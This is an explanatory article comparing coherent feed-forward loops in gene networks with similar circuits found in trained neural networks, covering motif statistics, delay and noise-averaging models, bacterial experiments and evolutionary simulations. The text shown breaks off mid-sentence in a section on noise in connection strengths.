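# Does Gradient Descent Find Coherent Feed-Forward Loops for the Same Reasons as Evolution?

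## What is a coherent feed-forward loop, and what is the question about it?

A feed-forward loop is a circuit of three elements in which A acts on C both directly and through an intermediate, B. Despite its name, the circuit has no cycle, because every connection points forwards. The loop is coherent when the direct and indirect routes push C in the same direction.

Biologists know the circuit from gene regulation, where A and B are transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA and turn genes up or down) and C is a gene that both control. Coherent loops occur in gene networks far more often than random wiring would produce. The usual explanation is that natural selection favored them because a cell with such a loop can respond to a lasting signal but ignore a brief one, when responding to the brief one would be harmful.

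In artificial neural networks, an algorithm called gradient descent, rather than evolution, sets the strength of the connections during training. The question arose when researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, described paths in a language model as coherent feed-forward loops, the name that the systems biologist Uri Alon and his colleagues use for the gene circuit. The shared name is not evidence that the two circuits arose for the same reasons, and whether they did is still an open question.

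### Wiring, signs and gates

The route from A to C is the direct path, and the route from A through B to C is the indirect path. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) defined the loop with an example from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, in which a protein called Crp regulates the gene for a second protein, AraC, and both proteins regulate araBAD, a group of genes for using the sugar arabinose. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* (Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues) points out that A is always the input, B the internal element and C the output, so no two positions are interchangeable.

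Each of the three links can activate (+) or repress (−), which gives eight sign patterns. Mangan and Alon (2003) analysed all eight in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*. The sign of the indirect path is the product of the signs of its two links. For example, if A represses B and B represses C, then more A means less B, and less B means more C, so the indirect path activates C. The loop is coherent when the direct and indirect paths have the same sign.

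| A on B | B on C | Indirect path (product) | Coherent if A on C is | Incoherent if A on C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + (coherent type 1) | − (incoherent type 3) |
| − | + | − | − (coherent type 2) | + (incoherent type 4) |
| + | − | − | − (coherent type 3) | + (incoherent type 1) |
| − | − | + | + (coherent type 4) | − (incoherent type 2) |

The same rule in calculus covers networks whose elements take any value rather than just on and off. A small change in A alters C by

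dC/dA = ∂C/∂A + (∂C/∂B × ∂B/∂A),

where the term before the plus sign is the direct path and the bracket is the indirect path. Sign coherence means that the two terms have the same sign. A quick check on any diagram is to count the repressing links: an even number (none or two) makes the loop coherent, an odd number makes it incoherent. In the type 1 coherent loop, all three links activate. It is the commonest of the four coherent types in gene networks, and most of the biological argument concerns it.

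People often conflate three claims about such a circuit. The wiring claim is that the links from A to B, B to C and A to C exist. The sign claim is that the two paths from A to C have the same overall sign. The gate claim is about how C combines its inputs. Under an AND gate, C responds only when both paths are active, whereas under an OR gate either path is enough. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of the online textbook Biocircuits, counts 16 possible circuits, since each of the eight sign patterns can have either gate.

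A coherent feed-forward loop acts as the filter that biologists describe only when it combines an AND gate with a delay. B takes time to build up, so a brief pulse in A ends before B reaches the level that an AND-gated C requires. If C has an OR gate instead, with the same wiring and signs, the pulse reaches C at once by the direct path. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* attributes the loop's essential behaviour to the difference in delay between the paths and the logic at the target.

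A wiring diagram doesn't show how C combines its inputs, even if it gives the sign of every connection. Suppose C adds up two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when the total passes a threshold, as a simple artificial neuron does. C is then an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5 and an OR gate if it is 0.5. Someone who finds the wiring and the agreeing signs in a trained network therefore still has to check how C combines its inputs and find something that corresponds to the delay.

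We can conclude even less from wiring without signs. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, found 424 feed-forward loops in one logic chip, where comparable random circuits averaged about two. Kashtan and colleagues found that in five such chips, between 70 and 100 per cent of the loops were part of a single five-element pattern, which comes from a standard module of four NAND gates that computes "one input or the other, but not both". A NAND gate switches off only when both its inputs are on, so every link in the pattern represses, and three repressing links make an incoherent loop. Engineers put these loops there on purpose, but the loops don't appear to filter brief signals.

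### Counting a motif

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs more often in a network than in comparable randomised networks. The comparison is necessary because some loops arise by chance, particularly where a few regulators control many genes. The randomised networks are the null model, and whether a pattern counts as a motif depends on which null model is used.

Shen-Orr and colleagues worked from a database of 577 regulatory interactions among 424 operons, an operon being a run of neighbouring genes that the cell reads out as a unit. To build a random counterpart, they in effect cut every arrow in half and joined each loose tail to a randomly chosen loose head. Every operon kept its original number of incoming and outgoing arrows, and only the partners changed. They made 1,000 such networks and counted the loops in each. A common summary of the result is the Z-score:

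Z = (observed count − mean count in the null model) / standard deviation in the null model.

The *E. coli* network had 34 coherent loops, while the randomised networks had a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 3, so Z = (34 − 4.4) / 3 ≈ 9.9. The excess of incoherent loops was much weaker, with 6 in the *E. coli* network against 2.5 ± 2 in the randomised networks (Z = 1.75).

These numbers mainly show that feed-forward loops of either kind are unusually common, and they give weaker support for coherence. The real network had 40 loops, nearly six times the random networks' average of 6.9. Coherent loops made up 85 per cent of the real total and about 64 per cent of the random one (4.4 out of 6.9). Under the null model, we would therefore expect about 25 of the 40 loops to be coherent, modestly fewer than the 34 observed. The 40 loops are also not 40 independent cases, since they belong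 to only 22 regulatory systems.

Signs need their own null model because activation and repression are rarely equally common. If three quarters of all links activate and signs fall independently, then 27 loops in 64 (42 per cent) will have three activating links, and 36 in 64 (56 per cent) will be coherent, even without selection. Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, made this kind of correction for 3,938 feed-forward loops in 122 published models of gene networks, where about 74 per cent of the links activate. Type 1 was by far the most common loop, as expected by chance. But all four coherent types, including the three with two repressing links, were more common than expected, while only one of the four incoherent types was. This is better evidence for the sign claim than the *E. coli* count, although experts picked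 the genes in each model, so the models are not a random sample of what cells contain.

Motif counts also vary with the kind of network. Milo and colleagues found the feed-forward loop over-represented in yeast as well as in *E. coli*, and less strikingly among the neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (125 loops against 90 ± 10). It was under-represented in food webs, where an arrow means that one species eats another. Milo and colleagues suggested that information-processing networks share the loop because of its function. This is a reasonable guess, but a Z-score cannot establish it. A high score rules out only the possibility that nodes with fixed numbers of links were connected at random. They also cautioned that functionally important patterns can fail to stand out statistically, so a low score does not show that a pattern is useless.

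### Two ways of searching for a network

Natural selection and gradient descent can both be seen as searches through a vast range of possible networks for ones that perform well. In evolution, the changes come from mutations, which alter DNA regardless of whether the change will help. A mutation may create, destroy, strengthen or weaken a regulatory link. A variant's fitness is its expected number of offspring, and fitter variants tend to spread. Some harmless or useless variants also spread by chance, especially in small populations.

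In gradient descent, the measure of performance is the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. The algorithm works out, for every connection weight *w*, how steeply the loss L would change with that weight, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size. If the slope for some weight is 2 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2. Training repeats this for all the weights, often millions of times.

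For the loop, the most important difference between gene networks and neural networks is how they get their links. A gene network gains a link when a mutation creates one, and the link then has to survive. A typical neural network starts training with all its permitted links at small random strengths, and gradient descent strengthens some and weakens others. Saying that a neural network contains the loop is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that a bacterium does.

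### The question, and four possible causes

When gradient descent produces more coherent feed-forward loops than a suitable null model predicts, is it because the loops protect the output against noise or spurious signals, and did evolution produce them for the same reason? A spurious signal is a brief input to which responding would be a harmful mistake. Evolution produced the loops for this reason if the protection led organisms with the loop to leave more descendants. Gradient descent did so if the protection lowered the loss and so steered the weight updates. If either explanation is right, the loop should be rarer where there is nothing to protect against, which can be tested. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* describes the value of the loop's delay to cells that must filter noisy inputs as a hypothesis, so the biological explanation is not a given either.

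Protection is one kind of function, and function is one of four possible causes of a loop's presence. Protection can itself take different forms. Persistence detection means responding to a lasting signal while ignoring a brief one, and it needs the AND gate and the delay. Noise averaging means reducing random variation in an output by spreading its control over several agreeing paths, and it can work without a delay. That variation might include intrinsic noise, which arises inside the network itself. A loop may also have a function unrelated to noise, as the loops in the logic chips do.

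The biases of the search process could also produce loops, whether or not they help. In *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, Camas and Poyatos (2008) found that a neutral model, with no selection for the circuits, produces many feed-forward loops because regulators with many targets tend to share some of those targets. They still judged a substantial group of the regulatory structures to be adaptive. Gradient descent has different biases. If a direct and an indirect path can each lower the loss, an update will generally strengthen both, even when one would have been enough.

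A neural network's architecture may largely determine which feed-forward loops it contains before training begins. Many networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer so that later layers receive it directly. In the extreme case, ten elements are arranged in a fixed order and each is linked to all the later ones. Any three of them form a feed-forward loop, so the network starts with 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 loops, and if the signs are random, about 60 of them will be coherent. The rewiring test also fails on this network, because no reshuffling that preserves each element's number of incoming and outgoing links can change it. Every "random" version is identical to the original, so the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score is undefined.

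The remaining possible cause is the method of measurement, since researchers have to decide what counts as an element, a link and a fair comparison. In *E. coli*, the count depended on merging several binding sites into one link and leaving out interactions of unknown sign, although Shen-Orr and colleagues report that there was still an excess of loops after a quarter of the connections were removed or randomly rearranged. The choices are wider in a language model. Researchers often work from an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt, and they have to leave out influences below some cut-off to keep it readable. A low cut-off will leave a third feature between nearly every pair of connected features, while a high one removes the weaker of a loop's two paths, so the loop no longer appears in the diagram.

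## How does the loop filter noise in a cell?

A coherent feed-forward loop can filter out a brief signal because C switches on only after B has built up. In a type 1 loop with an AND gate at C, for example, the cell already contains protein A in an inactive form, and the signal is a small molecule that activates it almost at once. Active A binds to the DNA beside the genes for B and C. The cell starts making B, but C stays off until B crosses a threshold, which takes several minutes.

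When the signal ends, A quickly becomes inactive. The AND gate has lost one of its two inputs, so the cell stops making C at once, even though plenty of B remains.

### How long is the delay?

While A is active, the cell makes B at a constant rate β. It also loses a fixed fraction α of its B per minute, partly because proteins break down and partly because a growing cell dilutes its contents:

dB/dt = β − αB.

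B stops rising when production balances loss, at B_max = β/α. If the cell starts with no B, then after *t* minutes

B(t) = B_max (1 − e^(−αt)).

C switches on when B reaches the threshold K. Setting B(T) = K and solving for T gives the delay:

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/B_max)].

A higher threshold K lengthens the delay, and faster removal of B shortens it if B_max stays the same. If K is above B_max, C never switches on.

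Suppose α is 0.02 per minute and K is half of B_max. The delay is then 50 × ln 2, or about 35 minutes. A 20-minute pulse brings B to only 33 per cent of its maximum, so C stays off. A 60-minute signal brings B to 70 per cent, and the cell makes C for the last 25 minutes.

With an OR gate, A can switch C on alone, so C starts without delay. When the signal ends, the remaining B keeps C on until B falls below K. After a long signal this takes (1/α) ln(B_max/K), which is also 35 minutes here. This matches the AND gate's delay only because K is half of B_max. If K were a fifth of B_max, an AND gate would delay switching on by 11 minutes, while an OR gate would delay switching off by 80 minutes.

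The table compares both gates with a circuit that has only one of the two paths, using the same numbers.

| Signal | Direct path only | Indirect path only | Loop with AND gate | Loop with OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute pulse | C on for 20 minutes | C stays off | C stays off | C on for 20 minutes |
| 60-minute signal | C on from 0 to 60 | C on from 35 to 77 | C on from 35 to 60 | C on from 0 to 77 |
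| 20-minute gap in a long signal | C off during the gap | C stays on | C off during the gap | C stays on |

The indirect path alone filters out the 20-minute pulse. With an AND gate, the direct path also turns C off quickly when the signal ends. Without the direct path, C would stay on for another 17 minutes after the 60-minute signal ended.

The loop rejects isolated pulses better than rapid bursts, because B left over from one pulse adds to the B made in the next. If 20-minute pulses arrive with 20-minute gaps between them, B peaks at 33 per cent of its maximum in the first pulse, 48 per cent in the second and 54 per cent in the third, so the third pulse switches C on for about five minutes.

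Real gates are also less sharp than a threshold. In *Description of chemical systems by means of response functions*, the AND gate is a product, with C made at a rate proportional to A × B, so C starts to appear as soon as there is any B. Such a gate weakens the response to brief signals but does not eliminate it. With the same α as before, a 20-minute pulse would produce 18 per cent as much C as the direct path alone would at full rate, and a 60-minute signal would produce 42 per cent.

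*The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* confirms mathematically that the coherent loop responds later than a gene under simple regulation. But the size of the delay, and how much it differs between switching on and off, depend on how tightly the proteins bind, how fast the cell makes them and how steeply the genes respond. Two loops with identical wiring and signs can therefore filter noise very differently.

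### Experiments on the delay

*The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon, 2003) tested the prediction in living *E. coli*. The experiment used the arabinose loop, in which Crp is A, AraC is B and the sugar-using genes are C. The signal was cAMP, a small molecule that activates Crp and is made by the bacterium when it runs short of glucose. AraC needs arabinose to activate the genes, so the loop responds to cAMP only when arabinose is present.

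Mangan and colleagues compared the arabinose system with the lactose system. Crp also activates the lactose genes, but it does not control their other regulator, LacI, so there is no feed-forward loop. The researchers used green fluorescent protein to track the activity of both sets of genes after abrupt changes in cAMP. When they added cAMP, the arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes. When they removed it, the arabinose genes showed no such delay in switching off.

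Spurious pulses of cAMP also last roughly twenty minutes when *E. coli* moves between growth conditions, so the delay is about the right length to filter them out. This match doesn't show that natural selection produced the loop for that purpose.

The experiment is good evidence that the arabinose system has a one-sided delay. It is weaker evidence that the loop causes it, because the arabinose and lactose systems differ in other ways too. One complication is that the cell makes a significant amount of AraC even without help from Crp, as *Structurally robust biological networks* points out. If B starts at B₀ instead of zero, the delay becomes

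T = (1/α) ln[(B_max − B₀)/(B_max − K)].

In the worked example, starting with B at 20 per cent of its maximum would cut the delay from 35 minutes to 23, and starting with B above the threshold would remove it. The experiment used lasting changes in cAMP, so the claim that the cell ignores brief pulses is inferred from the delay.

Kalir and colleagues (2005), in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, studied the genes for flagella, the rotating filaments that *E. coli* uses to swim. Here A is the regulator FlhDC, B is the regulator FliA, and C is a group of genes for the flagellar motor. C adds its two inputs, so either regulator can activate it alone. *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* treats this arrangement as an OR gate, but losing A reduces the production of C to whatever B can support, whereas an ideal OR gate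 would keep production at the full rate.

The motor genes switched on without a delay but stayed active for about an hour after the signal from FlhDC stopped, which is about as long as the cell needs to build a complete motor. Without working FliA, the genes switched off as soon as the signal stopped. Because this comparison removes B from the same system, it is stronger evidence than the arabinose experiment that the indirect path causes the delay. The delay was also present in a circuit with at least two additional feedback loops. However, the experiment shows protection only against a brief loss of signal, since a brief pulse of FlhDC activity would still switch the genes on.

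Building a loop from scratch is a harder test because it shows whether the wiring alone is enough to filter noise. Researchers can do this in cell-free systems, which are extracts of broken-open cells, or mixtures of purified components, that can read genes and make proteins. Lee and Maerkl (2024), in *Regulatory Components for Bacterial Cell-Free Systems Engineering*, explain that these systems let researchers add components directly and control the amount of DNA precisely. Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Cell-Free Characterization of Coherent Feed-Forward Loop-Based Synthetic Genetic Circuits*, built a coherent loop this way and tested it with persistent and short inputs. The loop reduced unwanted background output but filtered short inputs poorly. This result is consistent with the delay equation, in which a loop barely delays its output if B crosses the threshold early.

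### Noise averaging is a different function

So far, "noise" has meant a brief signal that the cell would do better to ignore. Persistence detection uses a slow path and an AND gate to filter out this kind of noise, but they also delay the cell's response to real signals. Persistence detection therefore helps the cell only if false responses harm it more than late ones do.

Noise also includes random variation in the amounts of the proteins themselves. Some of this is intrinsic noise, which arises because a cell often has only a few copies of a molecule and makes them at irregular moments. To see how agreeing paths can average it out, suppose that C responds to the average of two inputs, each of which carries the same signal plus a random error of variance σ². The signal survives the averaging, while the variance of the error becomes

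σ²(1 + ρ)/2,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance halves. If both inputs have exactly the same error, ρ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. The paths have to agree in sign, because otherwise the signal would cancel while independent errors would not.

This is a problem for the feed-forward loop, because B takes its orders from A. Any random variation in A reaches C by both paths. Kontogeorgaki, Sánchez-García and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-processing by signaling networks*, derived a formula for how much noise a network passes from its input to its output, assuming that every element responds in proportion to its inputs and decays at the same rate. For a loop whose direct path has strength *a* and whose indirect path has strength *b*, the formula gives

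R = a²/2 + 3ab/4 + 3b²/8,

where R is the variance of the output divided by that of the input. The middle term is positive when the paths agree, so the shared noise reinforces itself. It is negative when they disagree, which is one way an incoherent loop can suppress noise.

A fair comparison keeps *a* + *b* the same, so that the circuits respond equally strongly to a lasting signal. With a total strength of 1, the direct path alone gives R = 0.5, an equal split between the paths gives 0.41, and the indirect path alone gives 0.375. The loop therefore passes on less of A's noise than the direct path alone, but more than the indirect path alone. The improvement comes from B responding slowly, which smooths out fast fluctuations, and not from having two paths. Kontogeorgaki and colleagues found more generally that networks dense in directed paths handle input noise poorly.

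The loop is more likely to filter noise that arises separately along its two paths. Gui, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Noise Decomposition Principle in a Coherent Feed-Forward Transcriptional Regulatory Loop*, compared a full loop with its direct path alone and its indirect path alone. They traced the variation in C to its sources mathematically and checked the results against simulations of individual chemical reactions. C added its inputs, so the loop had no AND gate. The full loop had the least noise relative to the average amount of C, especially when A was scarce.

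Much of this advantage may come from the full loop making more C, rather than from averaging. Adding a path adds input, and a more plentiful protein is usually less noisy relative to its average. We can check this with Gui and colleagues' equations. If A is held constant at the level where, acting alone, it would drive C at half its maximum rate, the full loop has 41 per cent less noise than the direct path, measured as variance divided by the squared mean. But it also makes 71 per cent more C, which by itself would reduce the noise by 42 per cent, so in this case the greater quantity of C accounts for the whole benefit.

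The full loop is also less responsive at that point, because its target is already close to its maximum rate. A lasting 1 per cent rise in A increases C by 0.5 per cent through the direct path alone, but by only 0.08 per cent in the full loop. A circuit can show little noise simply because it hardly responds to anything, so a fair test must also measure how well it transmits the signal.

*Systematic analysis of noise reduction properties of coupled and isolated feed-forward loops* (Chakravarty and Csikász-Nagy, 2021) measured both noise and responsiveness in models of proteins that activate and inactivate one another, which is faster than switching genes on and off. Each model received a noisy input at five levels. Among 12 single feed-forward loops, the type 1 loop with an OR gate had the least noise in its output and responded most strongly to changes in the average input. The study matched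 the loops' average outputs at a low input level but compared their noise at a higher one, so differences in average output may have affected this result too.

Loops with AND gates were noisier than the same loops with OR gates. Chakravarty and Csikász-Nagy attribute this to fluctuations that travel down both paths and reinforce each other where they meet. For example, if A and B are both 10 per cent too high, their average is 10 per cent too high, but their product is 21 per cent too high.

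Rejecting brief pulses therefore favors an AND gate, while averaging favors an OR gate or a sum. If B became as fast as A, the loop would no longer detect persistence, but it would still average any independent errors in the two paths.

### Other circuits that can tell brief signals from lasting ones

Even a cell that needs to detect persistent signals doesn't have to use a coherent feed-forward loop. Gerardin, Reddy and Lim (2019), in *The Design Principles of Biochemical Timers*, searched the possible networks of three interacting enzymes for those that respond only after a minimum duration of stimulation. They measured how steeply each network's response rose as the stimulus got longer, and found five classes of core circuit that could detect persistence.

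The two most robust classes were double inhibition, where the signal inhibits an inhibitor, and positive feedback combined with an AND gate. In positive feedback, an element's activity promotes more of itself, which can also keep a cell committed to a response after the signal has gone. Gerardin and colleagues found combinations of these two designs in natural timers, including some that control cell division and the activation of immune cells. Since they studied enzymes, their ranking may not carry over to gene networks, where the parts work more slowly and under different constraints. But it does mean that we wouldn't expect a feed-forward loop just because a cell needs to ignore brief signals.

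The loop may still be preferable for some tasks. Guantes, Estrada and Poyatos (2010), in *Trade-offs and Noise Tolerance in Signal Detection by Genetic Circuits*, modelled a signal acting on a pair of interacting components. When the pair contained feedback, there was a trade-off between detecting the signal's strength and detecting how rapidly it varied. Adding a direct link from the signal to the output, as in a feed-forward loop, changed this trade-off greatly, and coherent loops could do both tasks well despite molecular noise.

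## Did natural selection favour the loop because it filters noise?

Evolutionary biologists would call the loop an adaptation for filtering only if natural selection favored it because it filters out brief signals. Even if the loop does filter them, that may not be why the cell has it, just as blood is red but animals don't have blood because of its color.

### Where the loop is common

Feed-forward loops are over-represented in the gene networks of both *E. coli* and yeast, but the loops are made of different genes in each species. Matthew Hahn, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California at Davis, told *Genome Biology* (2004) that the same circuits seemed to be evolving independently in different genomes. Selection could explain this, since a useful design should evolve repeatedly, but so could a tendency for mutations in both species to create loops.

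The evidence from the worm *C. elegans* is weaker. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) made the first count of the worm's neural circuits to use the predicted sign of each connection. The network has 297 neurons and 3,638 chemical connections. They predicted each sign from the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron releases and the receptors on the receiving neuron, which gave 1,555 excitatory connections, 553 inhibitory ones and 1,530 of unknown sign. Their null model kept the wiring fixed and shuffled the neurotransmitters among the neurons, so it tested only the arrangement of signs.

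The coherent loop with three excitatory links, the neural equivalent of type 1, was over-represented (Z-score 3.09). So were two kinds of incoherent loop (3.09 and 4.18), but the other three coherent types were not. The type 1 result also failed a robustness test, because the number of these loops fell significantly when Szilagyi and colleagues randomly changed 10 per cent of the signs to imitate errors in their predictions. They advise against treating the loop as a core feature of the worm's nervous system.

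Some of that fall would be expected even if the signs had been random to begin with. About 74 per cent of the connections with a known sign are excitatory. Reversing 10 per cent of the known signs at random would lower that share to about 69 per cent and the chance that three links are all excitatory from 0.41 to 0.33, so the count would fall by nearly a fifth. The failed test shows that the count is sensitive to errors, but the excess could still be real. With 42 per cent of the signs unknown, though, the worm data offer little support for the idea that evolution prefers coherent loops.

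A count of loops can be evidence of selection for filtering only if the null model includes everything else that could produce loops, such as patterns of mutation and the tendency of gene networks to be hierarchical. This is the main problem with counts, and better data would not solve it. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, call building such a null model a near-impossible task. They compared many simulated networks that evolved with and without selection for filtering, instead of randomising a finished network.

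### Evolving the loop in a simulation

Each simulated genome began with three genes for activators, three for repressors and one for an effector, the protein whose level determined fitness. Every gene had a stretch of 150 DNA letters beside it where regulators could bind. Each regulator recognised a sequence of eight letters and bound more weakly if one or two didn't match. Mutations could change the DNA letters, duplicate or delete genes, turn activators into repressors, and alter how fast the cell made and removed each protein. Most of the parameter values came from yeast. Genes switched on and off at random, so the networks had intrinsic noise.

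Xiong and colleagues tested each network in two environments. The effector was beneficial in one, where the signal came on and stayed on, and harmful in the other, where the signal lasted only 10 minutes. The harmful environment counted twice as much towards fitness, and making any protein slightly reduced fitness. Each test ran for 90 minutes after a warm-up of random length, so a network could not succeed by using an internal timer instead of responding to the signal.

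The program tested one mutant at a time. It estimated the mutant's fitness from 200 simulations in each environment and replaced the current network with the mutant if the mutant's estimate was higher. Because the estimates were noisy, a slightly harmful mutation was sometimes accepted, as can happen in a real population. Each run continued for 50,000 replacements.

The effector gene switched on only when at least two activators were bound beside it. If the signal and an intermediate regulator each had one binding site there, the gene needed both, which made an AND gate. If either had two sites that did not overlap, it could switch the gene on alone. Mutations that added or removed binding sites could therefore change the gate.

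In the first experiment, the signal could bind directly to the effector gene, so it served as A. The network needed only an intermediate activator and an AND gate to complete the loop. Xiong and colleagues describe this as the easiest case they could devise.

Fitness rose in every run, but the final values formed separate high and low groups. AND-gated loops were common in the 25 high-fitness runs but not in the low-fitness runs, which had become stuck on poorer solutions. Loops without an AND gate showed the reverse pattern. If mutation alone had produced the loops, there would be no obvious reason for the AND gate to be associated with high fitness.

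The researchers then repeated the experiment under three control conditions.

| Condition | What selection rewarded | AND-gated loops |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful spurious signal | Responding to a lasting signal and ignoring a 10-minute one | Common in high-fitness runs |
| No selection | Nothing, since every mutation was accepted | Much rarer |
| No spurious signal | Responding to a constant signal and staying off without one | Much rarer |
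| Harmless spurious signal | Responding to a constant signal, with no penalty for responding to a brief one beyond the cost of making protein | Much rarer |

The run without selection shows that mutation alone does not explain the AND-gated loops, and the run with no spurious signal shows that a general need to respond to signals does not explain them either. The harmless signal is the most informative control, because the network still receives brief pulses but gains almost nothing by ignoring them. Together, the controls show that the harm done by false responses is the cause. A similar design could work for trained neural networks.

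Loops were about equally common in the high-fitness and low-fitness control runs, so the comparison would have changed little if the researchers had picked out the high-fitness runs in each control too, instead of pooling all the runs. The low-fitness runs also show that a need for filtering does not guarantee that evolution will find the loop.

#### Links that appear by chance

The controls still contained some feed-forward loops, though few had AND gates. This is because weak links are easy to come by. The chance that a random eight-letter sequence differs from a regulator's preferred sequence in exactly two places is

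28 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75² ≈ 0.0038,

where 28 is the number of ways to choose the two places. A regulator can bind at 137 positions beside each gene, in either of two directions, so we would expect 0.0038 × 137 × 2 ≈ 1 weak site by chance. In other words, each regulator has about one weak link to every gene before selection does anything.

When Xiong and colleagues excluded these weak sites, most of the loops in the controls disappeared, as did most of the loops without AND gates in the successful runs. The AND-gated loops in those runs remained. A count that includes every link, however weak, could therefore include many loops that did not arise through selection.

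#### Breaking the AND gate

The team also tested whether the evolved loops were useful. In each of the 25 high-fitness runs, they added one binding site beside the effector gene, for either the signal or the slow intermediate regulator. Whichever of the two had the extra site could then by itself switch on the effector, which destroyed the AND gate but left the three links in place.

Fitness rose slightly when the signal was constant, because the cell responded sooner, but fell by more when the signal was brief, because the cell now made the harmful effector. Overall, fitness fell. This is stronger evidence than the count because it shows that the AND gate improves fitness in these networks by filtering out brief signals.

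Even the best networks filtered imperfectly and made some effector during the 10-minute signal, so they also benefited from stopping quickly when the signal ended. Xiong and colleagues meant to select only for a delay in switching on, but in effect they selected for a fast switch-off too, which an AND-gated loop also provides.

The study's main weakness is that its design made the loop easy to find. The effector gene needed two activators from the start, so an AND gate was always within a few mutations, and the signal could act directly on the effector. The network could change only its gene regulation, whereas real cells can also respond through proteins that modify one another.

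An earlier simulation, by Warmflash, François and Siggia (2012), did allow proteins to interact, and feed-forward loops did not evolve under selection for a delayed response. Two other designs outperformed the loop even when the researchers imposed its wiring. In one, the signal inhibited an inhibitor. The other used positive feedback, though Xiong and colleagues regard it as essentially an AND-gated loop whose intermediate also has an AND gate. They also argue that the inhibitor design had an unfair advantage, because the simulation ignored the burden of making the inhibitor all the time. The disagreement suggests that whether the loop evolves depends on which other designs are possible and how much of a burden each part places on the cell.

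### The diamond: a different circuit for the same job

A signal from outside the cell often can't act directly on the gene that produces the response, so Xiong and colleagues ran another 238 simulations in which the signal could bind only beside the genes for regulators. They compared the 30 runs with the highest fitness, the 30 with the lowest and 30 from around the middle. AND-gated loops occurred mainly in the best runs, but many networks had evolved a different circuit, which the researchers called a diamond.

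A diamond has four elements. The signal activates two regulators, and both activate the effector through an AND gate. Neither regulator acts on the other, so there is no feed-forward loop. Both paths have the same number of steps, but one regulator reaches its final level faster because the cell removes it faster. The effector turns on only after the slower regulator has built up, just as C in a loop turns on only after B has built up.

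The diamond therefore filters brief signals as the feed-forward loop does, by combining a fast path, a slow path and an AND gate, but its delay comes from the properties of the proteins rather than from an extra step. A count of feed-forward loops would not include it. Isolated diamonds appeared in all three fitness groups, which suggests that they are easier to evolve than the loop.

#### When the only noise was internal

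The researchers then repeated the controls with the signal still unable to act directly on the effector. Once they excluded weak binding sites, isolated AND-gated loops evolved only under selection to filter out an external spurious signal. Diamonds also evolved without a spurious signal, and did so even more often.

Those diamonds were still filtering noise. In 15 of the 37 runs that had evolved a diamond without an external spurious signal, the researchers could break its AND gate without interference from other circuits. Breaking the gate reduced fitness in the environment where the effector was harmful, even though the signal never came on there. This was probably because the cell occasionally made one of the regulators by accident, which was enough to switch on the effector without the AND gate.

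Xiong and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the loop didn't evolve for this purpose, even though it also needs an AND gate. One is that the loop is slower, because the cell has to make the fast regulator before that regulator can switch on the slow one. In a diamond, the signal activates both at once. A long delay is a waste if most false signals are short, as internal ones tend to be. For example, if their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 minutes, only 5 per cent last longer than 6 minutes.

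The other possible reason is that one accidental activation in the loop can cause another. Suppose each regulator in a diamond independently has a 5 per cent chance of being accidentally active at some moment. The chance that both are active is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. In a loop, the fast regulator activates the slow one. If its accidental activity triggers the slow one half the time, the chance of a false response is at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, which is ten times as high. These figures are illustrative, and the simulations did not establish which explanation matters more.

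Either way, the result counts against a simple version of the noise explanation. In these simulations, noise favored two agreeing paths, but the kind of noise determined whether those paths formed a feed-forward loop.

Diamonds are not over-represented in the gene networks of bacteria or yeast, but this does not necessarily contradict the simulations. The simulated diamonds begin with an external signal, which a map of gene regulation would not include, so a diamond would look like two unrelated regulators that share a target. The loops would remain visible because all three of their elements are inside the gene network. Diamonds are over-represented in networks of interacting signalling proteins and in networks of neurons, where their top element is more likely to be on the map.

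### Noise in the connections

Noise can also favor coherent loops when there is no brief signal to ignore. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026), in *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?*, simulated the evolution of networks whose connections varied randomly in strength from one individual to the next. Each gene was either on (+1) or off (−1), and repeatedly updated its state by the rule

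Pᵢ(next) = sign of Σⱼ WᵢⱼXᵢⱼPⱼ,

where Pⱼ is the state of gene j, Wᵢⱼ is the inherited strength of its effect on gene i, and Xᵢⱼ is the noise. Each X was a random positive number with an average of 1. The noise could therefore strengthen or weaken a connection but could not change its sign.

Each population had a fixed target that specified which genes should end up on and which off. All the networks in a population started from the same state, and those that settled closer to the target were more likely to enter the next generation. Offspring combined connections from two parents and had one new mutation on average.

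Across 30 populations per condition, the share of feed-forward loops that were coherent was 0.504 in networks that had not evolved, 0.519 after evolution without noise, and 0.716 after evolution with strong noise. Both increases were statistically significant, but the one due to noise was much larger.

Noise makes selection favour networks with fewer wrong connections because each gene adds up its inputs. Suppose five inputs of equal strength push a gene towards its correct state and two push it the wrong way. Without noise, the five outweigh the two, so the wrong connections do no harm. Strong noise shrinks most connections but greatly strengthens a few. If one wrong connection grows to six times its usual strength while the others shrink, it can outweigh the correct ones. Networks with fewer wrong connections are therefore more reliable.

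Coherence follows from this. To support the target, the link from A to B should have the sign P_A × P_B, since genes that should match need activation and genes that should differ need repression. The sign of the path from A through B to C is then

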